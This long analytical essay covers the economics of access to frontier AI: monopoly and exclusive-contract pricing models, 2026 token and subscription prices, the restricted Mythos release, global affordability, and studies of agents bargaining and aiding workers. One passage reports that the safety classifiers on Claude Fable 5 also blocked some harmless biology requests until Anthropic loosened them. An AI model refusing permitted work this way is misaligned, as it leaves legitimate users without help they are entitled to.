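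Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable set of plans for a monopolist whose customers differ in how many tasks they have and how valuable those tasks are. They assume that every token costs the company the same to process and that each extra token used on a task helps less than the one before. Serving everyone would be efficient, because the first few tokens on any worthwhile task are so valuable. But in their worked example, the monopolist turns away about 56% of potential customers, since a plan cheap enough for them would also attract customers who would otherwise buy a more expensive one.

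The monopolist can do this with plans that combine an upfront fee and a price per token. In the example, the customers who value the model most pay only what each token costs to process. But their upfront fee is more than eight times that of a customer halfway up the scale, who pays twice the processing cost per token. So a low price per token doesn't show that a company lacks market power, because it may collect its profit through the fee.

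In the example, if the company can specify how many tokens a customer uses on each task, rather than only the total, it turns away slightly fewer people (50%) and avoids losing about 10% of its profit.

*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, a later paper by the same three economists, revised in 2026, finds that the best plans have customers commit to spending a certain amount, which they then use to buy tokens at cost. The paper matches each part of its theory to plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub sell. The match is only weak evidence of monopoly, because companies in many industries with several sellers also offer tiers and discounts to big customers.

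Some price tiers would probably exist even under competition. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) analyses a monopolist that sells the same tokens at different speeds, on faster or slower hardware. Impatient customers choose the fast hardware and patient ones choose the cheaper hardware. Customers gain nothing by hiding how impatient they are, because the tier most profitable for the seller is also the one they prefer. Fast hardware costs more to run, so competing companies would also have reason to charge more for it.

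Bergemann and colleagues compare a monopolist's menu with that of a leader whose customers can also use an open-weight model at cost. Customers with the least valuable work use only the open model. The leader sells those in the middle just enough of its own model that they don't use the open one. It sells those with the most valuable work whatever amount suits it best, although the open model limits what it can charge them. People the monopolist would have turned away therefore get AI, but not the best AI.

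### Selling to one customer, or to nobody

A company might make more money by using AGI than by selling access to it. Suppose it could earn $200,000 a year by trading in financial markets, compared with the $139,000 it could make from sales. The higher trading profit alone wouldn't be enough reason to stop selling, because a company with plenty of compute could do both. It would have to choose only if compute were scarce or if its trading profits depended on other traders not having AGI.

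If compute is scarce, each place the company sells brings in at most $9,900, so it will keep any place that would earn more than that for its own use. If the company is worried about competition, its choice depends on who the customers are. Suppose the ten firms are also traders, and selling to them would cut the company's trading profits from $200,000 to $20,000. Selling to everyone would then bring in $159,000, including trading profits. Selling only to the hundred people would bring in $240,000. If the company couldn't stop those people from passing their access on to traders, it would sell to nobody and make $200,000 from trading.

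The company could also sell a share in the AGI's results. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) considers a monopolist who can either sell information to traders or invest using it and sell them shares in the portfolio. Selling the information can capture more of its value, while selling shares gives the owner more control over how it is used. An AI company could similarly offer shares in a fund run by its AGI, which would give outsiders some of the gains without letting them use the AGI.

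Exclusive contracts make sense when AGI is valuable mainly because competitors don't have it. Suppose two banks compete for the same clients. If only one has AGI, it gains $50,000 a year and the other loses $30,000. If both have it, neither gains anything. The company can still charge each bank $30,000, because a bank would lose that much if only its rival had AGI. After the $200 cost of serving both banks, the company makes $59,800, and both banks are worse off than if nobody had invented AGI.

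An exclusive contract is even more profitable. A bank would pay up to $80,000 for one: the $50,000 it would gain plus the $30,000 it would lose if its rival got the contract instead. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that buyers will pay more to keep a rival from buying. It also shows that some buyers do best to stay out of the sale, even though its outcome still affects them.

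A seller can even charge for not selling. Suppose a bank would lose $60,000 if its rival alone had AGI. An exclusive contract is now worth up to $110,000, but the company could collect $60,000 from each bank, or $120,000 in total, for promising to sell to neither. Selling to both would earn nearly as much, because each would pay $60,000 to avoid that loss. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) proves that a seller is better off not selling, while still collecting payments, when the harm to those who miss out is much greater than the value to the buyer.

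Their example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia and the United States had no use for the missiles but were very worried about who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments from both countries, including $350 million from the United States in 1994 towards dismantling them. Governments afraid of what a rival might do with AGI could make similar payments to a company.

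The value of an exclusive contract depends heavily on the seller's market power. If a second company sells equally good AGI, a bank that missed out on the contract can buy from that company instead, so exclusivity is worth very little. The seller also has to convince each bank that it would otherwise sell to a rival, and that it will keep its promise of exclusivity. Competition authorities would probably scrutinize a company that charged a bank to withhold AGI from its rivals.

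A company might prefer to have few customers even if none of them asked for an exclusive contract. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) looks at firms that build products on one provider's model and pay to adapt it using their own data. When these firms compete harder on price, they adapt the model less, and under some conditions the provider's profits fall, whereas harder competition on quality always raises its profits. The provider might therefore be more willing to supply several firms that compete to make better products than several that sell similar products at ever lower prices.

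It could also sell to its competitors but give them worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells AI to app developers while running an app of its own. The company can hold the developers back without raising its price, for example by giving its own app faster answers. The paper assumes a single AI supplier but argues that its model also applies to some markets with several. A developer that has built its product around one AI model's particular features can't easily change suppliers, so a supplier can have power over that developer without a monopoly. Software that sends each request to whichever AI model suits it best makes switching easier.

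### AI as an expensive import

Most countries would have to buy AGI from a foreign company. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model such a country, where firms' payments for AI go abroad. They think the model may also roughly fit a country whose own AI companies make large profits that don't reach most of the population.

The economy in the model has two sectors, and neither exports. In one, many firms make slightly different products and new firms can enter freely. These firms adopt AI completely or not at all, and those that adopt it no longer need any unskilled workers. Those workers have to find jobs in the other sector, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, so their wages fall.

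The AI company can charge two kinds of fee. A usage fee is a payment for each unit of AI a firm uses, so it raises the cost of everything the firm makes. An access fee is a fixed payment for permission to use the AI. It doesn't make an extra unit more expensive to produce, but fewer firms can afford to enter the market, so consumers have less choice. In standard pricing theory, a monopolist with a fixed number of customers does best to keep the usage fee close to cost and take its profit through the access fee. In this model, an access fee drives firms out of the market, so the monopolist usually charges both.

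The fees can't rise without limit, because a firm could go back to employing people. This has also become cheaper, since the arrival of AI has pushed wages down. Firms will use AI only if

usage fee ≤ m × (F/(F + A))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s,

where m is the cost of making one unit with human workers at the new, lower wages, s is the cost of the skilled work still needed with AI, F is the firm's other fixed costs, A is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Suppose m is $40, s is $5 and σ is 3. With no access fee, the AI company can charge up to $35 per unit. If it charges an access fee equal to the firm's other fixed costs, the most it can charge per unit falls to about $23. A government that capped only the usage fee would therefore leave the company room to raise the access fee, and Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators would have to control both.

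Unskilled workers can suffer "double harm". They may lose when AI arrives, even at a low price, because their wages fall, and then lose again when the AI company raises its price. The second loss occurs because firms in this model have completely replaced their unskilled workers, so a slightly higher fee doesn't bring back any jobs and makes the firms' products more expensive for everyone, including the workers they replaced. Economists would normally expect a higher price to help these workers, since expensive machines make people more attractive to employ.

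Competition among AI suppliers could prevent the second harm but not necessarily the first, because cheap AI would replace the same workers. The second harm is also uncertain. When the fee rises, firms in the AI sector produce less and some of their skilled workers move to the other sector. If skilled and unskilled workers there can easily do each other's jobs, both groups lose. But if they need each other, as a surgeon needs a porter, unskilled workers may gain from the arrival of skilled ones.

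Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about high prices. Restrepo, whose argument about wages after AGI appeared earlier, also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. They start from a standard rule for a monopolist that wants as much profit as possible:

(price − cost)/price = 1/ε,

where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 3, the best price is one and a half times the cost.

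They apply this to 525 American occupations, assuming that an AI can do the work in each one at half the cost of people. Suppose people charge $100 for a job, so the AI's cost is $50. At first the monopolist charges about $66, a markup of 32%, because it still has to compete with the people who used to do the work. As those workers move to other occupations, it raises the price to $75. Human and AI work are interchangeable in this model, so a person who does the job also gets $66 at first. If competing companies sold the AI at cost, that person would get only $50. Monopoly pricing therefore protects workers to some extent, but their customers pay more than they would under competition.

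Lehr and Restrepo still think that a company that cared about the public should charge much less than a monopolist would. A company that gave the public's gains half as much weight as its own profits would at first charge about 15% above its costs, rather than 32%. Customers' gains from cheap AI far outweigh the harm to poorer workers, partly because low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. The average American cashier, for example, lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income. Lehr and Restrepo say a higher price might be justified for the first few years, to give workers time to adjust.

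The two models differ mainly on whether firms would go back to hiring people if AI became somewhat more expensive. This probably depends on the job and on how long ago the firm switched. A law firm that still has junior lawyers can give them back the contracts it had been sending to an AI, but a company that closed its call centres five years ago won't reopen them over a 10% rise in its AI bill. Athey and Scott Morton point out that whole countries could lose skills and suppliers that would be expensive to rebuild, which would leave them less able to bargain over the price of AI. The protection that Lehr and Restrepo find could therefore weaken over time, as the people and firms that could do the work without AI disappear.

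## Who can use the strongest AI today, and what does it cost?

Anyone with a bank card in a supported country can use the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released, though not for some work on hacking, biology and chemistry. Light use costs $20 a month, while a company that runs many AI agents at once can easily spend thousands of times as much. Nobody outside the companies can buy the stronger models they haven't released.

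### Price per token

Developers and businesses pay separately for input tokens, which they send to the model, and output tokens, which the model writes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. The table shows list prices per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | $10 | $50 |
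| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, from 1 December) | $4 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, September) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Prices for the top models fell in November. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That was a fifth less than OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2, as Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. A company with no close competitor would have had little reason to make either cut.

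Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers on 10 November at even lower rates of $2 and $10, and announced that both would double on 1 December, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). After the increase, Carbon still costs half as much per token as Fable, and it beats Fable on one of the business tests that Anthropic itself published.

Most work doesn't need any of these models. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, which costs half as much as Fable, for most everyday coding and office work. Luna's output costs one-eightieth as much as Fable's. Open-weight models can be cheaper too, though the best one in Mozilla's comparison still cost 60% as much as the leading model.

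### What a long task costs

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a long task. An AI agent works in steps, such as opening a file, changing it and running a test, and the model rereads the whole conversation at each step. Companies therefore store ("cache") the earlier text and charge much less for rereading it.

Suppose an agent takes 150 steps to fix a program. The conversation grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, of which the agent writes 150,000. On average it rereads 100,000 tokens at each step, or 15 million in total. The table compares the cost of this task on Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model in June, and on Fable 5.2.

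| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the conversation | 15 million | $15.00 | $3.00 |
| Storing new text | 200,000 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Writing | 150,000 | $7.50 | $6.00 |
| Total | | $25.00 | $11.00 |

The list price fell by 20% between the two models, but this bill is 56% lower, mainly because Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text from $1 per million tokens to $0.20. Without any discount for stored text, rereading alone would cost $120.

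A model that costs more per token can be cheaper per task if it uses fewer tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task in Anthropic's own tests on a set of hard programming tasks. Opus 5.5, whose tokens are half the price, scored nearly the same but cost $12.82 per task. Customers can choose how much a model reasons before it answers. At the maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and did worse than at the next setting down.

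OpenAI estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2 on another test, Agents' Last Exam, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). The two models have the same list price, so if OpenAI is right, nearly all of the difference comes from how many tokens they use and how much text they can reread at a discount. OpenAI chose the test and made the estimate, so customers would benefit from trying both models on their own work.

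The largest projects cost far more than an individual can afford. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) reports that 1,000 Anthropic agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. If each agent used $11 worth of tokens an hour, a customer would pay $330,000 for a similar job.

### Paying for speed

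Customers can pay more to get the same model's answers sooner. Fable's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, $16 and $80 per million tokens. OpenAI also charges double for its fast mode and sells a faster one called Ultrafast. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price through February 2027 and six times from March, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). It will then cost $48 and $240 per million tokens, the highest rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

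OpenAI charges less when customers can wait. It takes 30% off if it has two hours to finish the work, 40% off if it has eight, and half off for work sent in large batches. From March, a million tokens of Astra's output will cost from $20 to $240, depending on how soon the customer wants them. Someone translating an archive can wait, but a bank under attack by hackers may need the fastest answers available.

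### Subscriptions

Most individuals pay by the month instead of by the token. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and includes limited use of GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's tools for office work and programming. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three more plans, at $100, $200 and $500, and only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast. Google's consumer plans that include Carbon cost about $100 and $200 a month.

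Anthropic's cheaper plans give less access to Fable. Free users can't use Fable or Opus, the next model down. The Pro plan includes Opus, but subscribers have to buy credits to use Fable. On the Max plan, which costs $100 a month, subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Pro subscribers could do the same until 19 July, when a promotion for Fable 5 ended, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

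These plans are a bargain for people who use them heavily. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reported in June that a $200 Claude plan could use up $8,000 worth of tokens. That is the tokens' list price, not their cost to Anthropic, and few subscribers use their whole allowance. But the firm's later figures also point to a large subsidy. According to *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026), subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue and can take up over 40% of the compute it uses to run its models. If so, other customers bring in 90% of the revenue using the remaining 60% of the compute, and they pay about six times as much as subscribers per unit of compute.

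Megalaa and colleagues think that the subsidy can still make sense as a way to win customers. That gives subscribers some protection while companies compete for them. In September, OpenAI told people on its $200 plan that it would reduce their allowance, then cancelled the reduction. Anthropic has repeatedly backed down from planned cuts, partly because OpenAI was being more generous. A company without competitors wouldn't need to win customers this way, and it could reduce what subscribers get while charging the same price. Subscribers might not even notice, because their usage meters show only a percentage of an allowance that the company can change.

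### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. These organisations paid $25 and $125 per million tokens, according to Quartz (2026).

The restriction was controversial, partly because it was hard to tell how dangerous the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

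A head start also helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI showed 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix, though many maintainers are volunteers and Anthropic can't make them work faster.

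Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could protect themselves first, and everyone else had to wait. Even if it chose well, those left out had no say in the decision.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which initially went only to selected partners, but Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Over 95% of early sessions never triggered a classifier. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

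The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's AI. Blocking such copying protects Anthropic's business, and may also protect the public, because a copy might not have the safeguards. The safeguards also blocked some harmless work, and Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards to block far fewer legitimate requests.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement for the latest models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and they now cost the same. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to the restricted abilities, and Anthropic decides whom to approve. The two perform similarly on other work. On a test of scientific research, for example, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. But if a company without approval asks Fable to help test its own defences, the answer may come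 from Opus 4.8, a much older model, however much the company is willing to pay.

Google and OpenAI have similar arrangements. Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon nearly two weeks before everyone else, and still offers them a specialised version with fewer guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to approved internal research. It also tightened its restrictions on hacking when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

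So far, the public has gotten access between two weeks and about two months after the first outside users. These delays are short, but they don't include the time when only the company's own staff had the model. The companies also chose the delays voluntarily, while competitors were close behind.

### Who can afford $20 or $200 a month?

A price that is trivial in one country can be unaffordable in another. The table compares two subscription prices with figures from the US Census Bureau, Britain's Office for National Statistics, Malaysia's Department of Statistics and India's statistics ministry, converted at approximate exchange rates from the time.

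| | Monthly amount | $20 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, median household income, 2024 | $6,980 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Britain, median full-time pay, 2024 | $4,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Malaysia, median household income, 2022 | $1,440 | 1.4% | 14% |
| India, average spending by an urban family of four, 2023–24 | $340 | 6% | 60% |
| India, average spending by a rural family of four, 2023–24 | $200 | 10% | 100% |

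The rows aren't strictly comparable. The British figure is for one worker, and the Indian figures are for spending, which leaves out savings. The Indian figures are also averages, which richer families pull up, so a typical Indian family would probably need an even larger share of its spending to buy a plan. Still, the differences are too large for these details to explain. The $200 plan takes about the same share of an American household's income as a $10 plan would take of an urban Indian family's spending.

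Free versions narrow the gap. In July, OpenAI's free users could use GPT-5.6 Terra, then the company's middle model, in its tools for work and programming. People who can't pay therefore have useful AI, but it is weaker than what a $20 subscriber gets, and they can use less of it.

### Old abilities get cheaper, new ones start expensive

The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, three weeks after launching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI attributed the cut to greater efficiency, and Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI did not cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful model in the range, that day.

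Cheaper models also catch up with earlier expensive ones. In Anthropic's published comparison, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on 11 of the 12 measures that give ordinary scores for both, and costs 40% as much per token. The saving on a whole task may be smaller if Opus uses more tokens.

| | Earlier output price | Later output price |
|---|---|---|
| Same model: GPT-5.6 Luna | about $6 (early July) | $1.20 (30 July) |
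| Similar ability: Fable 5.1, then Opus 5.5 | $50 | $20 |
| Anthropic's strongest model on sale | $125 (April, selected organisations only) | $40 (November, with safeguards for the public) |

Even the newest level of ability costs about two thirds less than it did in April. Most of that drop came in June, when Anthropic opened the model to the public. Since then, the list price of its best public model has fallen by only a fifth.

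The best available result may still be getting more expensive, because customers can spend more on each answer. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At high effort, the drawing cost 18 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 12 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. At maximum effort, it rose from 63 cents to 89 cents, even though the newer model's tokens were a fifth cheaper. OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan has gone from $200 a month in April to $500. Someone who has to outdo a well-funded opponent may therefore need to spend more, even as last year's abilities get cheaper every month.

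## Does unequal access to AI make people and countries more unequal?

Differences in access matter more when an AI acts for someone than when it only answers questions. An AI agent can find a supplier, bargain over the price and file a complaint if the goods arrive broken. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways access to agents can be unequal. The first is availability, or whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on law, price, language, skill and what companies sell. The second is quality, meaning how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, and which other systems it can use. The third is quantity, or how many agents a person can run.

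The amount of work people can buy from AI matters because human workers have limited hours. A brilliant lawyer works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, about the same as a mediocre one. Rich clients could always hire more lawyers, but they had to find them, pay them professional wages and manage them. AI agents remove most of that trouble. At the $11 per long task calculated earlier for Fable 5.2, a person with $110 can order ten such tasks, and a company with $1.1 million can order 100,000.

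Extra agents don't always help. If each agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem and they fail independently, ten agents have a 65% chance of solving it and fifty have a 99.5% chance, so a fifty-first adds almost nothing. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistake, fifty may do little better than one. But more agents still help when two sides are competing to be first. If both are looking for the same bargain, and every agent is equally likely to find it first, a side with ten agents will beat a side with 990 only 1% of the time.

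Cheap agents could still make people more equal than they are now. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might do better with a basic agent than without one, even against a landlord with a hundred good ones. Sharp and colleagues point out that agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes agentic inequality seriously but leaves open whether it would be worse than existing kinds of inequality, such as the power online platforms have over their users, which agents might reduce.

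### When a strong agent bargains with a weak one

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade, then had no say in the bargaining. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

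For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. These were colleagues trading cheap things, and many may not have cared about $2.50. But people who don't notice a bad deal won't complain or pay for a better agent, however large the loss.

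*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested larger purchases, including cars and houses, though only in simulation. Nine models haggled with one another, and the paper used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, as its example of a strong agent. When weaker models bought from R1, they paid about 2% more than R1 paid when buying from a copy of itself. When they sold to R1, they received 9.5% less on average. The percentage loss in profit would be larger. If a dealer bought a car for $16,000 and sold it for 9.5% less than $20,000, the profit would fall from $4,000 to $2,100. These results suggest that a small firm selling to large ones has more to lose from a weak agent than a shopper does.

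Weak agents also made mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12% of cases, and these mistakes were most serious when the budget was low.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found wider gaps. The buyer's share of the gains from a deal ranged from 62%, when OpenAI's o3 bought from a DeepSeek model, to 12%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3. Both the buyer and the seller differ between these two cases, so the gap of 50 percentage points doesn't show how much a buyer would gain just by switching to a better agent.

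Paying for more reasoning can matter as much as paying for a better model. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had AI models run a simulated shop that competed for 24 customers against three sellers following simple rules. GPT-5.4 made $266 when it answered without reasoning and $1,936 when it reasoned at length. But Opus 4.7 made half as much as the older Opus 4.6 at the same effort setting, and a statistical method from 1933 beat nine of the 21 combinations of model and settings. A careful buyer can therefore sometimes do better than one who spends more.

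The person giving the instructions can matter too. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), which Imas co-wrote, found that results were at least as unequal when people wrote instructions for AI agents as when they bargained for themselves, because some people were much better at instructing an agent. The agents all used the same model, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes. In Project Deal, by contrast, people who told Claude to bargain hard got no detectable benefit. Anthropic acknowledges the conflict, but it compared only aggressive instructions with milder ones, and there are many other ways to instruct an agent well or badly.

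The advantage of a better model also depends on how many other people have it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with a game in which 11 agents each choose one of two sides and the smaller side wins, much as drivers do best on the emptier of two roads. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage. With two or three Pro agents the advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

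The explanation is that the strong agents all spot the same opportunity. Suppose that each weak agent picks a certain side with probability ½ + ε, and that each strong agent expects this and picks the other side with probability q. The strong agents' advantage disappears once their share of the population reaches

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, this share is 25%. Above 25%, the strong agents crowd onto the side they expected to be empty. The experiment was small, and most bargaining doesn't reward people for being different. But where it does, as when traders chase the same mispriced stock, the company that controls the best model has another reason to sell it to very few customers or none.

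### Who gains when AI helps people work?

The best-known early study found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company, some of whom had an AI that suggested replies. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, novices and low-skilled workers became 34% more productive, while the most experienced hardly improved. The AI had learned what the best agents did, and its suggestions helped the others do the same.

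*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI and the less experienced gained most. In an experiment by METR, however, 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be at least 20% faster.

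Since then, AI has gone from finishing lines of code to doing whole tasks alone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through this change, from 2022 to 2026. The least active developers still gained most, but they aren't necessarily the least skilled. Developers who used all the tools recorded 180% more code changes but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. So equal help with writing code may do little to equalise what developers finish or earn.

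Expertise may matter more with agents than it did with the early assistants. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study of the programming tool Cursor, in which developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With autocomplete, less experienced developers accepted more. Accepting code isn't the same as producing good software, but Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that experienced developers also wrote more plans before letting the agent start.

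*Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users who seemed to be novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for other users. The ratings of expertise came from the sessions themselves, so some users may have looked like novices because their projects were going badly. Occupation mattered much less. People in most occupations did nearly as well as software engineers, and an accountant who knew exactly what a program should do could be rated an expert.

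Novices who use an agent can also match experts' work without gaining their skill. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices with coding agents submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Agent users in general did not do much better than others when they later had to extend the program. If a company raised its prices or withdrew its agent, these novices would have less skill to fall back on.

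The most worrying result for poorer countries comes from Kenya. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an experiment that ran there from May to November 2023. Researchers gave half of 640 small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4, which they used through WhatsApp. Four in five had never used generative AI. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Changes of that size would take an owner making $100 a month to $90, and one making $300 to $345.

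Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to follow. A support agent could send a suggested reply almost unchanged, but a shop owner had to decide whether cutting prices would bring in more customers or just lose money. A better model might give fewer suggestions that are bad for a particular shop, so the result may not hold for the AI of 2026.

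### Helping workers and replacing them

We can learn little about AGI from these studies, because people still did part of the work in all of them. The support tool narrowed the gap between novices and experts, but if AI answered every call, the company would need neither. Experienced programmers would also lose their advantage once AI could decide what to build and check the result. Sharp and colleagues likewise doubt that the early levelling would last if AI ran whole processes with little human input.

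Inequality would then depend much more on who owned the AI and other assets that earn income without work, as labour's share of income fell. The bargaining experiments may be a better guide, since people's agents would still compete with one another after AGI. But nobody knows whether the gap between the best agent and an affordable one would be larger or smaller than the gap between Opus and Haiku in those experiments.

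### Which countries use AI?

People in richer countries use AI more. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the "global North", roughly the rich countries, used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "global South". *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) measured use directly, by training a program to recognise AI-written code and running it on 80 million updates from 200,000 developers. At the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions in the United States, 22% in India and 12% in China. China is richer than India, so it was more likely behind because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

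Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. But someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe counts the same in user totals as a company that runs a thousand agents. The Cherie Blair Foundation's *Adopted, not embedded* (2026), a survey of 3,072 women entrepreneurs, similarly distinguishes trying AI tools from building them into a business.

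Older technologies followed this pattern. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that inventions now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, but the gap between how heavily rich and poor countries use them has widened.

### Why poor countries could fall further behind

A fixed delay creates a wider income gap when growth is faster, as with the head starts described earlier. If a poor country follows ten years behind a rich one, the rich country's income is 1.2 times the poor one's when both grow by 2% a year, but 2.6 times when both grow by 10%. At 10%, the poor country would be growing faster than almost any country has before, but its income would be a smaller fraction of the rich country's than it was at 2%.

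Low wages could cause some of the delay. Suppose a factory worker costs $48,000 a year in a rich country and $3,000 in a poor one. A robot that does the same work costs $48,000 a year now, and that cost halves every three years. Factories in the rich country could start switching today, but in the poor country a robot would cost more than a worker for the next twelve years.

This delay gives less protection to the many workers in the poor country who make goods for export. Suppose shipping adds $9,000 a year to the cost of each worker's output. After six years, a robot in the rich country costs $12,000, the same as a worker in the poor country plus shipping. Foreign customers then start to bring production home, six years before the poor country has any reason to buy robots of its own. Many countries have grown richer by using low wages to attract factories, and countries that haven't yet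 done so would lose that option.

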